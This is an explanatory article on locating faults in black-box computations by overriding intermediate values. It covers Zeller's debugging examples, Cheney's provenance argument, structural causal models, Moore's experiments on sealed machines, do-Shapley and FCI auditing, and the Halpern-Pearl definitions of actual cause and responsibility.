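# Explaining a black-box computation by intervening on its intermediate values

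## Black boxes, intermediate values and structural causal models

Intervening on intermediate values is a way to find out why a computation gave its result. An investigator pauses the computation partway, replaces a value it has computed with a different one, lets the remaining steps run as usual, and checks whether the result changes. Programmers do this to debug software, and researchers do it to learn which parts of a neural network contribute to an answer. The method can reveal some errors that an investigator cannot find by only changing the inputs and observing the outputs.

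A mathematical function assigns one output to each input. A program computes a function in steps and stores values in variables. Its state at a given moment consists of the values of all its variables. An intermediate value is a value that the program computes between input and output. Programs that compute the same function can have different intermediate values. For example, one program might compute 2x + 2 by doubling x and then adding two, while another might add one to x and then double the result. Given 3, both return 8, but the first computes 6 as its intermediate value and the second computes 4.

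### Three kinds of access

*Scientific Debugging*, by the computer scientist Andreas Zeller, works through a small program that should sort the numbers a user types in. Given 11 and 14, it prints "0 11". In a run shown in the slides for Zeller's *How Failures Come to be*, it correctly turns 9 8 7 into 7 8 9. Someone who can only choose a computation's inputs and see its outputs has black-box access to it. That is enough to discover both results, but it gives little idea of what distinguishes the two cases.

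Reading internal values gives more information. Zeller uses a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows its variables, to stop the program just as the sorting routine starts. At that point the list holds 11, 14 and 0, and *size*, the variable for its length, holds 3 instead of 2. The error therefore arose before sorting began, so the sorting routine, the obvious place to look, did not cause it.

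Zeller also overrides an internal value. Changing *size* from 3 to 2 in the paused program and letting it continue makes it print "11 14", so the wrong length contributed to the wrong output. That length comes from the line that calls the sorting routine. The line passes on the number of words in the user's command, which is one too many because it includes the program's name. The routine therefore also sorts whatever number lies in memory after the list. The same thing must have happened with 9 8 7, but there the stray number was evidently large enough to sort to the end, so the output was still correct.

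This case illustrates three terms used throughout the subject. A failure is a wrong output or a crash that an observer can see, such as "0 11". A defect is the faulty step or piece of code that someone has to correct, here the line that passes on the wrong count. An infected value is an intermediate value that is wrong given what the computation was meant to do, such as a *size* of 3. The terms follow Zeller (2003). *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* adds that a defect does not always lead to a failure, because it can run without infecting any value, and later steps can mask an infected value.

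Programmers were already familiar with these ideas. *Altering Execution* (1994), a page in the manual for the GNU debugger (GDB), describes how to store new values in variables during a run to find out whether correcting an apparent error would fix the rest of the run.

### Cheney's question about provenance

The formal argument came from James Cheney's *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (2010). Cheney was concerned with scientists who run large calculations across many machines and then have to convince others, and themselves, that the results are sound. Such systems often record how each result was produced, known as its provenance, and present that record as an explanation. Cheney asked what the record must contain to count as an explanation, and found two obvious answers unhelpful.

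One answer is to store the program and its inputs so that a reader can rerun the calculation and vary the inputs. Cheney judged this "nearly useless as an explanation", especially for people not trained in debugging black-box systems. The inputs may be gigabytes of climate data, which nobody can inspect by hand. The machines and software around the program are also inputs in a sense, but they change over the years and no record can fully capture them.

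The other answer is to store everything, but "everything" has no clear limit. Cheney asks whether it covers each function call, each instruction, each molecular interaction, or what the programmer ate for breakfast on the day of writing the code. Existing systems fell somewhere between these extremes, often without their designers stating what they kept or why. The Open Provenance Model, a draft standard of the time, used graphs of processes and their products and described the arrows as causal, but did not define what would make an arrow correct.

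Slides for Cheney's July 2010 talk on the paper show the difficulty using a provenance graph for a cake. The ingredients, mixing and baking are drawn separately, and then a single box labelled "baking-a-cake" covers it all. If only inputs and outputs count, the box explains the cake as well as the graph does. Anyone who thinks the graph explains more must therefore care about what happens inside the box, and needs a way to tell when a description of the inside is right. Cheney observed that people can neither see a black box's intermediate values nor learn anything by altering them, and illustrated this with a small formula that divides by zero for two reasons at once. Cheney proposed structural causal models as the remedy.

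### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a triple M = (U, V, F). U is a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and V is a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. For each variable X in V, F contains a function F_X that computes X from other variables. The model's causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from Y to X whenever F_X depends on Y. Cheney considers only models whose graphs contain no cycles. In these models, once the exogenous values are set, the endogenous variables can be computed in order, and each has exactly one possible value.

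The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a homely instance, a gas grill with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other exogenous variables are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) point out that the equals sign here works like an assignment in a programming language, in that the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse.

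An intervention, or override, sets a variable to a chosen value in place of what its function would compute. Cheney writes M[X:=x] for the model that results. It has the same variables as M, and its functions F′ are:

- F′_Y = the constant x, if Y is X
- F′_Y = F_Y, for every other variable Y

The second line matters most because it guarantees that the override affects other variables only through X. Suppose someone sets the flame to low by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it. The flame is now 1 and the meat comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3. In the graph, the override removes the arrows into Flame and keeps the arrows out of it, so it can affect only variables downstream of Flame.

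Setting a value is therefore different from observing it. A cook who sees a low flame, and knows that the gas is connected and the igniter pressed, can infer that the knob is at low, but a cook who produced the low flame with kerosene can infer nothing about the knob. When the variables are random, the distribution under an intervention generally differs from the distribution given an observation of the same value (*Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, 2026). In debugging, Zeller holds that observation yields facts about a run but only an experiment can establish a cause, because it takes a second run, with the suspect value altered, to see whether the failure goes away.

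### Programs as causal models

Straight-line code, in which every line runs once and assigns a value to a new variable, is already a structural causal model. The program's inputs form U, the variables it assigns form V, and each line is one function in F. The order of the lines rules out cycles. Overriding a variable means replacing its line with one that assigns a constant.

Most programs reuse their variables, though, and translating them needs care. Thomas Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* gives a short program about two neighbours who would each help Alf if the other is not already helping. A stands for Alf being in trouble, B and C for Bea and Cam going to help, and D and E for their respective intentions to help. All the variables start at 0. The first step sets D to 1 if Alf is in trouble and Cam is not going. The second sets E to 1 if Alf is in trouble and Bea is not going.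 The third copies D into B, and the fourth copies E into C.

If we set A to 1, both neighbours go, so B and C end at 1. If we also hold B at 1 from start to finish, the second step leaves E at 0, so C ends at 0. No structural causal model can behave this way, because in such a model, if setting A already makes B equal 1, also setting B to 1 cannot change anything else. The conflict arises because B names two values, Bea's whereabouts at the start and at the end. It disappears if we call them B0 and B1, since overriding B1 with 1 changes nothing, while overriding B0 with 1 keeps Cam at home. For Icard, who studies the meaning of "if" sentences in English, holding a variable fixed throughout is a useful extra ability. Separate names are better for locating errors, because an investigator with a debugger changes a variable at one particular moment.

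A loop becomes a causal model by the same device, with new variables for every pass. Another of Icard's programs simulates a race between a tortoise and a hare, whose positions after each pass are T0, T1, T2 and so on, and H0, H1, H2 and so on. The tortoise starts one step ahead and moves one step per pass. The hare stays put three times out of four, and otherwise leaps between one and seven steps. The random draws belong in U. Left alone, the hare has caught up by the second pass with a probability of about 0.36. Overriding H1 with 1 lowers this to about 0.21, because it removes the runs in which the hare leapt past the tortoise straight away. (Observing that H1 is 1 gives the same 0.21. The two operations agree here because nothing in the program influences both H1 and the later course of the race.)

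How many passes a loop makes can depend on the input, so the model may need an unlimited supply of variables. With that supply, it can represent any computation. Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, proved that causal models whose variables change step by step can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An intervention in their framework fixes one variable at one numbered step, so we can ask what would have happened if a cosmic ray had flipped a particular bit at a particular moment.

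The simplest neural networks need no such extension, since they have a fixed number of layers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small one as H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2). The input X is the only exogenous variable, and a given input and override fully determine every later value.

In all these cases the investigator already has the functions, which most scientists lack. An epidemiologist or an economist has to infer a causal model from data, and several different models may fit the same data equally well. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) contrasts interventions in the world, which test a causal model that nobody knows yet, with interventions in an artificial neural network, which reproduce an architecture that its builders already know. A programmer can also rerun a program with one value changed, whereas nobody can rerun an election without one of its ballot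 papers. For this reason Zeller claims that debugging is the only science that deals with actual causality. The claim is a little overstated, because it depends on runs that give the same result each time. Zeller acknowledges this, and the distributed calculations that worried Cheney often give different results.

Someone can have the functions without understanding them. In Zeller's example, one state of the GNU C compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, has 42,991 variables, and a run passes through millions or billions of such states. The hard part is deciding which values to look at, including what to count as a variable, which Halpern and Pearl leave to whoever builds the model.

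### Cheney's cake

Cheney's own example has few enough variables to check by hand. Each variable is true or false. Water, sugar, eggs, flour, butter and the pan are inputs, and four equations do the baking:

```
Mix    := (Water and Sugar and Eggs and Flour and Butter) xor U1
Batter := Mix xor U2
Bake   := (Batter and Pan) xor U3
Cake   := Bake xor U4
```

The error terms U1 to U4 stand for whatever might go wrong at each step, and the baker does not control them. Exclusive-or ("xor") is true when exactly one of its two parts is true, so an error term of 0 leaves a step's result unchanged and 1 flips it.

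Suppose all six inputs are present and something goes wrong in the oven, so U3 is 1 and the other error terms are 0. Then Mix and Batter are true, Bake is false, and there is no cake. The table shows what happens when an investigator makes various changes.

| Change | Mix | Batter | Bake | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | true | false | false |
| Override Batter to true | true | true | false | false |
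| Override Bake to true | true | true | true | true |
| Remove the pan | true | true | true | true |
| Remove the water | false | false | true | true |

Overriding Batter with its correct value changes nothing, because it already had that value, but overriding Bake with its correct value brings the cake back. Since the pan was there all along, the fault must lie in the step that computes Bake. The override has to use the correct value because forcing Batter to *false* also produces a cake, for the same reason that removing the water does, and would lead the investigator to blame the wrong step.

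Changes to the inputs mislead in this way. Removing the pan makes the cake appear, which wrongly suggests that the pan was the problem, and removing the water or any other single ingredient does the same. These absurd results come from the exclusive-or, which produces a cake when the oven is broken and an input is missing. A more realistic oven fault would spoil every bake, so all 64 combinations of inputs would give no cake and the baker would learn nothing from them.

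Even in Cheney's version, black-box access cannot distinguish some faults, whichever inputs are chosen. With either a fault in the oven (U3 = 1) or a fault in the final step (U4 = 1), the cake fails when all six inputs are present and appears for each of the other 63 combinations. Overriding Bake to true distinguishes the two faults in one run, because the cake appears if the oven was at fault and is still missing if the final step was.

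## What changing the inputs cannot reveal

The formula that Cheney used to show the limits of black-box access is:

f(x, y, z) = g(z) / ((x² − 1)y)

Here z stands for any number of other inputs, and g is a calculation on them that works properly. At x = 1 and y = 0 the denominator is zero, so f has no value. Changing x alone leaves the denominator at zero because y is still 0, and changing y alone leaves it at zero because x² − 1 is still 0. Changing z affects only the numerator. An investigator who changes the inputs one at a time will therefore conclude that none of them matters. To get a value, the investigator has to change y and set x to something other than 1 or −1 in the same run.

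A program might compute f in four steps:

```
a := x² − 1
d := a · y
n := g(z)
f := n / d
```

The table shows what various overrides do at x = 1 and y = 0. Since y is an input, overriding it is the same as changing the input.

| Override | a | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| a := 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| y := 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| a := 1 and y := 1 | 1 | 1 | g(z) |
| d := 1 | 0 | 1 | g(z) |

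Overriding d alone is enough, because both zeros reach the result only through d. That run shows that g and the division work and that the fault is in d or earlier. The overrides of a and y show that correcting either alone would not have helped.

Setting d to 1 makes f defined but does not give the right answer. If the user meant to enter x = 3 and y = 2, the denominator should have been 16, and the override returns a number sixteen times too large. Cheney calls such stand-ins "dummy valid results" and suggests them only for finding the problem. In this small case, reading the values would work just as well, since printing a, y and d shows three zeros.

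### How much the overrides save

Cheney wrote that without a view of the inside, finding a repair "would require many blind guesses". With 20 inputs, there are 20 single changes to try and then 190 pairs. If the denominator had three zero factors, each from a different input, there would be 1,140 triples to try, and with five zero factors there would be 15,504 sets of five. For each set of inputs, the investigator must also pick new values. Overriding the denominator takes one run, however many factors are zero.

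An investigator could instead change all 20 inputs at once, since almost any new values would avoid the two zeros. The investigator then puts the original values back one at a time and keeps each one that leaves f defined. Only the original values of x and y bring the failure back, so 20 runs identify the pair. Putting values back in blocks, and halving a block whenever the failure returns, takes about ten runs. Delta debugging automates this kind of search. If the program has ever worked, its user already has a working input to start from.

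Cheney's formula therefore shows that an investigator with only black-box access may need many runs, and Cheney claimed no more than that. The number of runs becomes a serious problem when few inputs work. Suppose a program crashes unless 20 yes-or-no settings match one particular pattern. There are 1,048,576 patterns, and every wrong one produces the same crash, so the investigator never learns whether a guess was close. Finding the pattern takes about half a million runs on average, while overriding the outcome of the comparison takes one run. An investigator who kept trying new patterns would still find the right one eventually.

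### A fault that no input can locate

In other cases, trying more inputs cannot locate the fault. Suppose a pipeline should compute v = x + 2 and then r = 3v, giving 3x + 6, but it returns 3x + 3 for every x. The first step may add one instead of two, or the second step may subtract three after tripling.

| | Intended | Adding step wrong | Tripling step wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding step | v = x + 2 | v = x + 1 | v = x + 2 |
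| Tripling step | r = 3v | r = 3v | r = 3v − 3 |
| Output | 3x + 6 | 3x + 3 | 3x + 3 |
| Output at x = 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Output at x = 1 with v := 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

No choice of inputs can distinguish the two faults, even if the investigator chooses each input based on the earlier outputs. The first input gives the same output under both faults, so the investigator chooses the same second input, which again gives the same output. The two records therefore remain identical after any number of runs. Overriding v with 3, the value it should have at x = 1, distinguishes the faults in one run.

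In Cheney's notation, a *causal function* is a family of functions f_τ, one for each set of overrides τ. Each f_τ takes the inputs and returns the values of all the variables, including the intermediate ones. The function f_∅ has no overrides. An investigator with black-box access sees only the final output of f_∅. The two faulty pipelines agree on that output for every x, but their outputs differ when τ sets v to 3.

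Reading v would also separate these two faults, since at x = 1 it is 2 if the adding step is wrong and 3 if the tripling step is. Overriding v also tests the tripling step on a value it did not receive in the original run. Consider a third pipeline, with v = x and r = 3v + 3, which also returns 3x + 3. At x = 1, v is 1, so the adding step is wrong, and an investigator who only reads v might stop there. Correcting v to 3 yields 12 instead of 9, which exposes a second fault in the tripling step. More generally, the steps v = x + c and r = 3v + 3 − 3c return 3x + 3 for any number c. Overriding v with 3 yields 12 − 3c, which differs for each c, so a single run distinguishes all of these pipelines.

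No user can tell from the outputs which step is wrong, and someone who only wants correct outputs does not need to know, because adding three to every output repairs any of these pipelines. The difference matters once people use the steps separately. A developer who replaces the tripling step with a correct one fixes the fault only if that step caused it, and a new program that reads v will get wrong numbers if the adding step was at fault.

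### Moore's sealed machines

The general question of what experiments can establish about a sealed machine is older than Cheney's paper. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, credit the first study of it to Edward Moore, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). Moore considered machines with a finite number of states. Each input symbol moves the machine to a next state, and each state shows an output symbol. The experimenter feeds in symbols, watches the outputs, and tries to work out which state the machine started in.

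Sometimes this is easy. In a three-state example from Calude and colleagues, the inputs a, a, b produce the outputs 0011, 0100 or 1000, depending on the starting state. But Moore proved that for some machines no single experiment can always identify the starting state, even though for every two states some experiment would tell them apart. A machine with one light and two buttons shows how this can happen:

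| State | Light | Button A leads to | Button B leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine starts in state 1. The light is off, which rules out only state 4. Pressing A would move the machine to state 4 from either state 1 or state 3, and no later experiment could determine which of them it came from. Pressing B would likewise make states 1 and 2 indistinguishable, since both lead to state 3. Whichever button the experimenter presses first, they lose information that pressing the other would have revealed.

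Two copies of the machine in the same starting state solve the problem. The experimenter presses A on one and B on the other. The first copy's light turns on and the second's stays off only if both started in state 1. Someone debugging an ordinary program can restart it to get as many copies as they need, but someone investigating a live system may have only one.

Finding the machine's final state is easier. Moore proved that if every two of a machine's n states are distinguishable, some experiment of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs determines its final state. For the machine above, that means at most six presses.

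All of this assumes that the experimenter has the machine's full table and lacks only its current state. Without the table, the experimenter can determine even less. Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in another. For example, a machine might behave exactly like the one above until the thousandth press. An upper limit on the number of states rules out such late differences if the testing goes on long enough.

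Even complete knowledge of a machine's behaviour is not enough to determine how it works. Calude and colleagues say that one machine *strongly simulates* another if each state of the second has a counterpart in the first with the same outputs, and the same input always leads from counterparts to counterparts. Ordinary simulation requires only that the outputs agree. Calude and colleagues give two ten-state machines that simulate each other, but neither strongly simulates the other. They also prove that all machines with the same behaviour have the same smallest version, apart from the names of its states. Merging all states that no experiment can tell apart produces this version. An experimenter working from outside can recover at most this smallest machine, and the real one may have many more states.

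### The argument and its premises

The case for intervening on intermediate values can now be put in general form. Suppose a computation gives a wrong output for some input, and an intermediate value v divides it into an earlier part, which computes v, and a later part, which computes the output from v. The argument has four premises:

1. Faults in the earlier part and faults in the later part can produce the same output for every input.
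2. The error passes through v, and the investigator can reach v.
3. The investigator can set v and leave the later part as it is.
4. The investigator knows what v and the output should have been in this run.

If the first premise holds, no experiment on the inputs can locate the fault. If the other three hold, the investigator can locate it by overriding v with its intended value and letting the later part run. If the output is now right, the earlier part must be faulty, because the later part would have given the right output in the original run if it had received the right v. If the output is still wrong, the later part is faulty, because it turned a correct value into an incorrect output. The earlier part may be faulty as well, which the investigator can check by reading v in the original run.

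Whether two faults are indistinguishable from outside depends on what the investigator already knows. Someone who is certain that the tripling step is correct can infer from the output 3x + 3 that v = x + 1, without an override. In practice, two faults can also be indistinguishable if they agree only on the inputs that someone can feasibly test. A single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values, so nobody will compare two programs on all of them. The oven and final-step faults in Cheney's cake agree on all 64 combinations of inputs, so no choice of inputs can distinguish them.

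An error may not pass entirely through v, even in a very small program. Suppose the adding step stores its result twice, as v and w, and the next step computes r = 2v + w. If the adding step adds one instead of two, then at x = 1 both values are 2 and the output is 6. Overriding v with 3 gives 8, which is still wrong, so the investigator would wrongly blame the later step. Overriding both v and w with 3 gives 9, the correct output. The investigator must therefore override everything that carries information from the earlier part to the later one. In the division formula, overriding d is enough, but overriding only a or only y is not.

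Setting a value in an ordinary program is easy with a debugger. It is harder in a calculation spread over many machines, where two runs may differ even without an override. The investigator then has to run the calculation repeatedly with and without the override and compare how often each version fails. An override can also create a situation that no ordinary run would produce, and the later steps may then behave in ways that reveal little about the original failure. Setting v to 3 avoids this problem because ordinary inputs also produce that value.

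Knowing the intended value is the most demanding requirement. Suppose the adding step is wrong, and the investigator mistakenly believes that v should be 2 at x = 1. The override replaces 2 with 2, the output is still 6, and the investigator blames the tripling step. Knowing that the whole pipeline should return 3x + 6 does not prevent this mistake, because the design could also have been v = x + 1 and r = 3v + 3. Under that design, a program that computes v = x + 1 and r = 3v has its fault in the second step. The location of the fault therefore depends on the design, and the investigator needs an oracle, a person or document that specifies what each step should produce. Crashes require less knowledge, since any nonzero d was enough to show that the division by zero came from the denominator.

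### Explanations from inputs and outputs alone

Sometimes an investigator cannot reach the intermediate values. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, note that independent auditors often lack access to a model's inner workings because its owner wants to protect intellectual property. The auditors can still learn a lot by intervening on the inputs. In an example from the paper, Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. When someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This suggests that skin colour affected the label, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

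With many inputs, the Shapley value gives a systematic way to divide responsibility among them. It comes from game theory, where it shares out a payoff among players. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, work with a causal version, the do-Shapley value. For a set S of input features, let ν(S) be the average output when an intervention fixes the features in S at their values in the case under study:

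ν(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)]

Features can be fixed one after another, in any order, until all are fixed. A feature's do-Shapley value is the average change in ν when that feature is fixed, taken over all possible orders. The values of all the features add up to the difference between ν with every feature fixed and ν with none fixed.

The do-Shapley calculation starts from ordinary runs, so it finds both causes of the failure in Cheney's formula, whereas changing single inputs in the failing run found nothing. Suppose the output is 1 if f is defined and 0 if it is not, and that x and y vary independently and almost never make the denominator zero. Then ν is about 1 with no features fixed, and fixing either x at 1 or y at 0 lowers it to 0. Whichever is fixed first gets the whole drop and the other gets none, so averaging over the orders gives each a value of about −1/2. With 20 inputs, the other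 18 have a value of 0.

The calculation can be long because K features form 2^K sets, or 1,048,576 for 20 features. Investigators usually sample some of the orders instead. Parafita and colleagues also skip sets that must give the same ν as a set they have already evaluated, which happens when a feature can influence the output only through other features that are already fixed. In random graphs where each possible arrow had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, skipping these sets removed about 90% of the total as the graphs grew. In a trial with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, it cut the time only from about 26 minutes to 21.

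The method also needs a causal graph of the features. Parafita and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Fixing someone's education may affect their seniority but should not affect their age. If the graph is wrong, the values may be wrong too. Even a correct graph describes only how the features influence one another in the world, not the steps inside the model.

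Sani and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows the graph. They start with features that people can interpret, such as the shape of a bird's wing, and a record of what the model predicted for each image. An algorithm called FCI first connects every pair of variables and then removes connections that statistical tests of independence do not support. What remains can include three kinds of link between a feature and the prediction:

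- a plain arrow, if the feature is a cause of the prediction
- a double-headed arrow, if the two are related only through some unrecorded common cause
- an arrow with a circle at its tail, if the feature may be a cause but the data cannot rule out an unrecorded common cause

They tested this on artificial images of bars, circles and triangles, with a classifier built to respond only to vertical and horizontal bars. Triangles tended to appear with horizontal bars, which the researchers left out of the recorded features. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause. It also correctly gave triangles a double-headed arrow, because they were related to the prediction only through the missing feature. A method that did not account for missing features would have marked triangles as important.

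The researchers then studied a network that sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 86.57% accuracy. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data, and the features that most consistently appeared as possible causes were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, the most consistent features were infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Two popular methods that highlight important pixels could mark a bird's body but could not separate wing shape from wing pattern, which occupy the same part of the picture.

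These results depend on people labelling the right features, and sometimes the data cannot rule out unrecorded common causes anywhere. They also describe a model's behaviour over many images, so they do not explain why it got a particular image wrong. Better data would ease some of these limits, but it would not locate a faulty step. FCI and the do-Shapley calculation use only the model's outputs, so they give the same explanation for two models that agree on every input. In the two-step pipeline, if x averages 0, its do-Shapley value at x = 1 is 6 − 3 = 3, whichever step is wrong. The correct pipeline has the same value, 9 − 6 = 3, because the error shifts every output by the same amount and so cancels out in the subtraction.

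## Which intermediate value was the cause

An investigator who can override every intermediate value in a failed run still has to decide which of them caused the failure. Under the usual test, which lawyers also use, a value is a but-for cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome.

Under the but-for test, the zero denominator d counts as a cause of the failure in Cheney's division example. The inputs x = 1 and y = 0 do not, because each was enough on its own to make d zero. This is overdetermination, a case in which two or more values were each enough to produce the outcome.

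### Testing a value under changed circumstances

The value x = 1 makes no difference while y is 0, but it would make a difference if y were 1. Halpern and Pearl built their 2005 definition of an actual cause on this idea. The investigator may change some other variables first and then apply the but-for test, within limits. Take a set of variables C with actual values c. Then C = c is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a particular run if three conditions hold:

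- AC1. In the actual run, C = c and φ both hold.
- AC2. There is a way to split the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes C) and W, and there are new values c′ for C and w′ for W, such that:
  - (a) φ does not hold in M[C:=c′, W:=w′]
  - (b) φ does hold in M[C:=c, W′:=w′, Z′:=z] for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the values in the actual run.
- AC3. No smaller part of C meets AC1 and AC2.

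Only endogenous variables can be causes, so x and y need equations of their own, which simply copy the numbers that the user typed.

To show that x = 1 is a cause of f being undefined, we put only y in W and set it to 1. Changing x to 3 then makes d equal 8, so f is defined and (a) holds. With x back at 1, the denominator is zero whether y is 1 or 0, and resetting other variables to their actual values does not change that, so (b) holds. AC3 holds automatically for a single variable. The same argument with x and y exchanged shows that y = 0 is also a cause.

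Condition (b) rules out values that had nothing to do with the failure, such as the numerator n. If we set d to 1 and give n any new value, f has a value, so n satisfies (a). But f has a value only because we changed d. If we return n to its actual value and keep d at 1, f still has a value, whereas (b) requires f to be undefined. Every other choice of W fails in the same way, so n is not a cause.

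Halpern and Pearl's first version, from 2001, required (b) only for W as a whole, not for its subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) recounts the case that led to the 2005 revision. One man loads a gun for a second man, who does not fire it, and a third man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the prisoner's death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2005 version excludes it because, if we take away only the third man's shot, the second man still does not fire and the prisoner lives.

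AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without it, lighting a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

### Halpern's simpler definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, kept AC1 and AC3 but replaced AC2. The investigator may now hold other variables at the values they had in the actual run, but may not give them new ones:

- AC2 (2015). There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and there are new values c′ for C, such that φ does not hold in M[C:=c′, W:=w].

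By this definition, x = 1 is not a cause, because we may no longer set y to 1. The pair is a cause because x and y have to change together, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause. Every version of the definition counts d as a cause, because d is a but-for cause and every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

| Value in the failed run | But-for cause? | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
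|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | no | cause | part of a cause, with y |
| y = 0 | no | cause | part of a cause, with x or with a |
| a = 0 | no | cause | part of a cause, with y |
| d = 0 | yes | cause | cause |
| n = g(z) | no | not a cause | not a cause |

The 2015 definition is more useful to someone who has to repair the run, because it shows whether one number or both must change. Cheney's formula needs both to change, but in g(z)/((x − 1)² + y²) changing either is enough, because the denominator is zero only when x = 1 and y = 0. The 2005 definition gives two separate causes for each formula, whereas the 2015 definition gives two separate causes for the new formula and one joint cause for Cheney's.

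Both definitions use only the equations, which are sometimes not enough to identify the cause. In an example Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, the assassin decides not to poison it, and the victim survives. The equations have the same form as in the division example, because the antidote and the absence of poison were each enough for survival. The antidote is therefore a cause under the 2005 definition and part of a cause under the 2015 one, but most people would say it did nothing. To fix this, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and disregards tests that rely on abnormal ones. To apply this method to a program, an investigator must know what the program normally does, which cannot be learned from the equations alone.

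### Degree of responsibility

So far, a value has been either a cause or not a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* introduced degrees of responsibility. A value that is not a cause has degree 0. Otherwise, its degree is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the value alters the outcome. In an election won 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one voter's choice decides the result, so each winning voter has a degree of 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has a degree of 1.

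In the division example, x = 1 and y = 0 each have degree 1/2, because one other change is needed first, and d = 0 has degree 1. If five inputs each contributed a zero factor, each would have degree 1/5. A low degree therefore means the failure is hard to repair by guessing at inputs.

The do-Shapley values of x and y in Cheney's formula were also 1/2 in size. They would be the same for g(z)/((x − 1)² + y²), which fails only if we fix both x and y, so the two share the drop equally. The degree of responsibility distinguishes the formulas, because x and y each have a degree of 1 in the second formula.

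### Pre-emption and masking

In pre-emption, one cause produces the outcome first and so prevents another from producing it. The standard example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. A model with only the two throws cannot tell them apart, since the bottle shatters if either person throws. Halpern and Pearl therefore add two intermediate values, SH for Suzy's rock hitting and BH for Billy's rock hitting:

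```
SH := ST
BH := BT and not SH
BS := SH or BH
```

ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, and BS for the bottle shattering. In the actual run, Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH is true) and Billy's doesn't (BH is false). If we hold BH at false and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause under the 2015 definition. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The 2005 definition gives the same answers.

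The models with and without SH and BH predict the same outcome for all four combinations of throws. Someone who could only choose who throws and then look at the bottle would never learn that Suzy broke it. The same problem can arise in programs. Suppose a program returns a stored result if it has one and otherwise computes it. If the stored result is wrong and the computation would have produced the same wrong result, the stored result caused the failure, but deleting it does not change the output.

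Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's 0. Suzy's is 1/2 because they remove Billy's throw before testing hers. Her degree would be 1 if they instead held BH (whether Billy's throw hits) at false, its value in the actual run, because the test would then change only Suzy's throw. But Billy, a perfect thrower, would throw and miss in that test, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that an investigator may want to exclude such combinations.

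Adding intermediate values to the division example can also change the answer. Suppose the program first computes three yes-or-no values, "only a is zero", "only y is zero" and "both are zero", and reports an error if any of them is true. In the failed run only the last is true. If we hold "only y is zero" at false and change x to 3, all three values are false and the error disappears. So x = 1 is now a cause on its own under the 2015 definition, although the program fails on exactly the same inputs as before. Halpern gives a forest-fire version of this case and considers the result a feature, because someone who includes such variables evidently cares how the outcome came about. For a programmer, it means that rewriting the code can change which values count as causes even if the program behaves the same.

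Masking occurs when a later step hides or corrects the effect of an error before it reaches the output. Suppose the pipeline that should return 3x + 6 adds one instead of two, and its tripling step wrongly adds three at the end. It returns 3(x + 1) + 3, which is correct for every x. Both steps are wrong, but no value can be the cause of a failure because the output never fails. A programmer who correctly repairs only the adding step produces the first visible failure, because the output becomes 3x + 9.

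### Following every link

An outcome can depend on a variable in general even if the variable's value is not a cause in a particular run. The equation for f uses n, so the causal graph has an arrow from n to f, and in most runs changing n changes f. But in the run with x = 1 and y = 0, the value of n is not a cause of the failure.

Provenance records can obscure this difference. The Open Provenance Model included rules for deriving new links from recorded ones. If a process used some data and generated a result, the result "was derived from" the data, and chains of such links produce further links. Cheney compared these links with actual causes. Following every chain finds all the actual causes, but also values that are not causes. In the division program, the links from f lead back to every input, so with 20 inputs they lead to all 20, although only two are actual causes.

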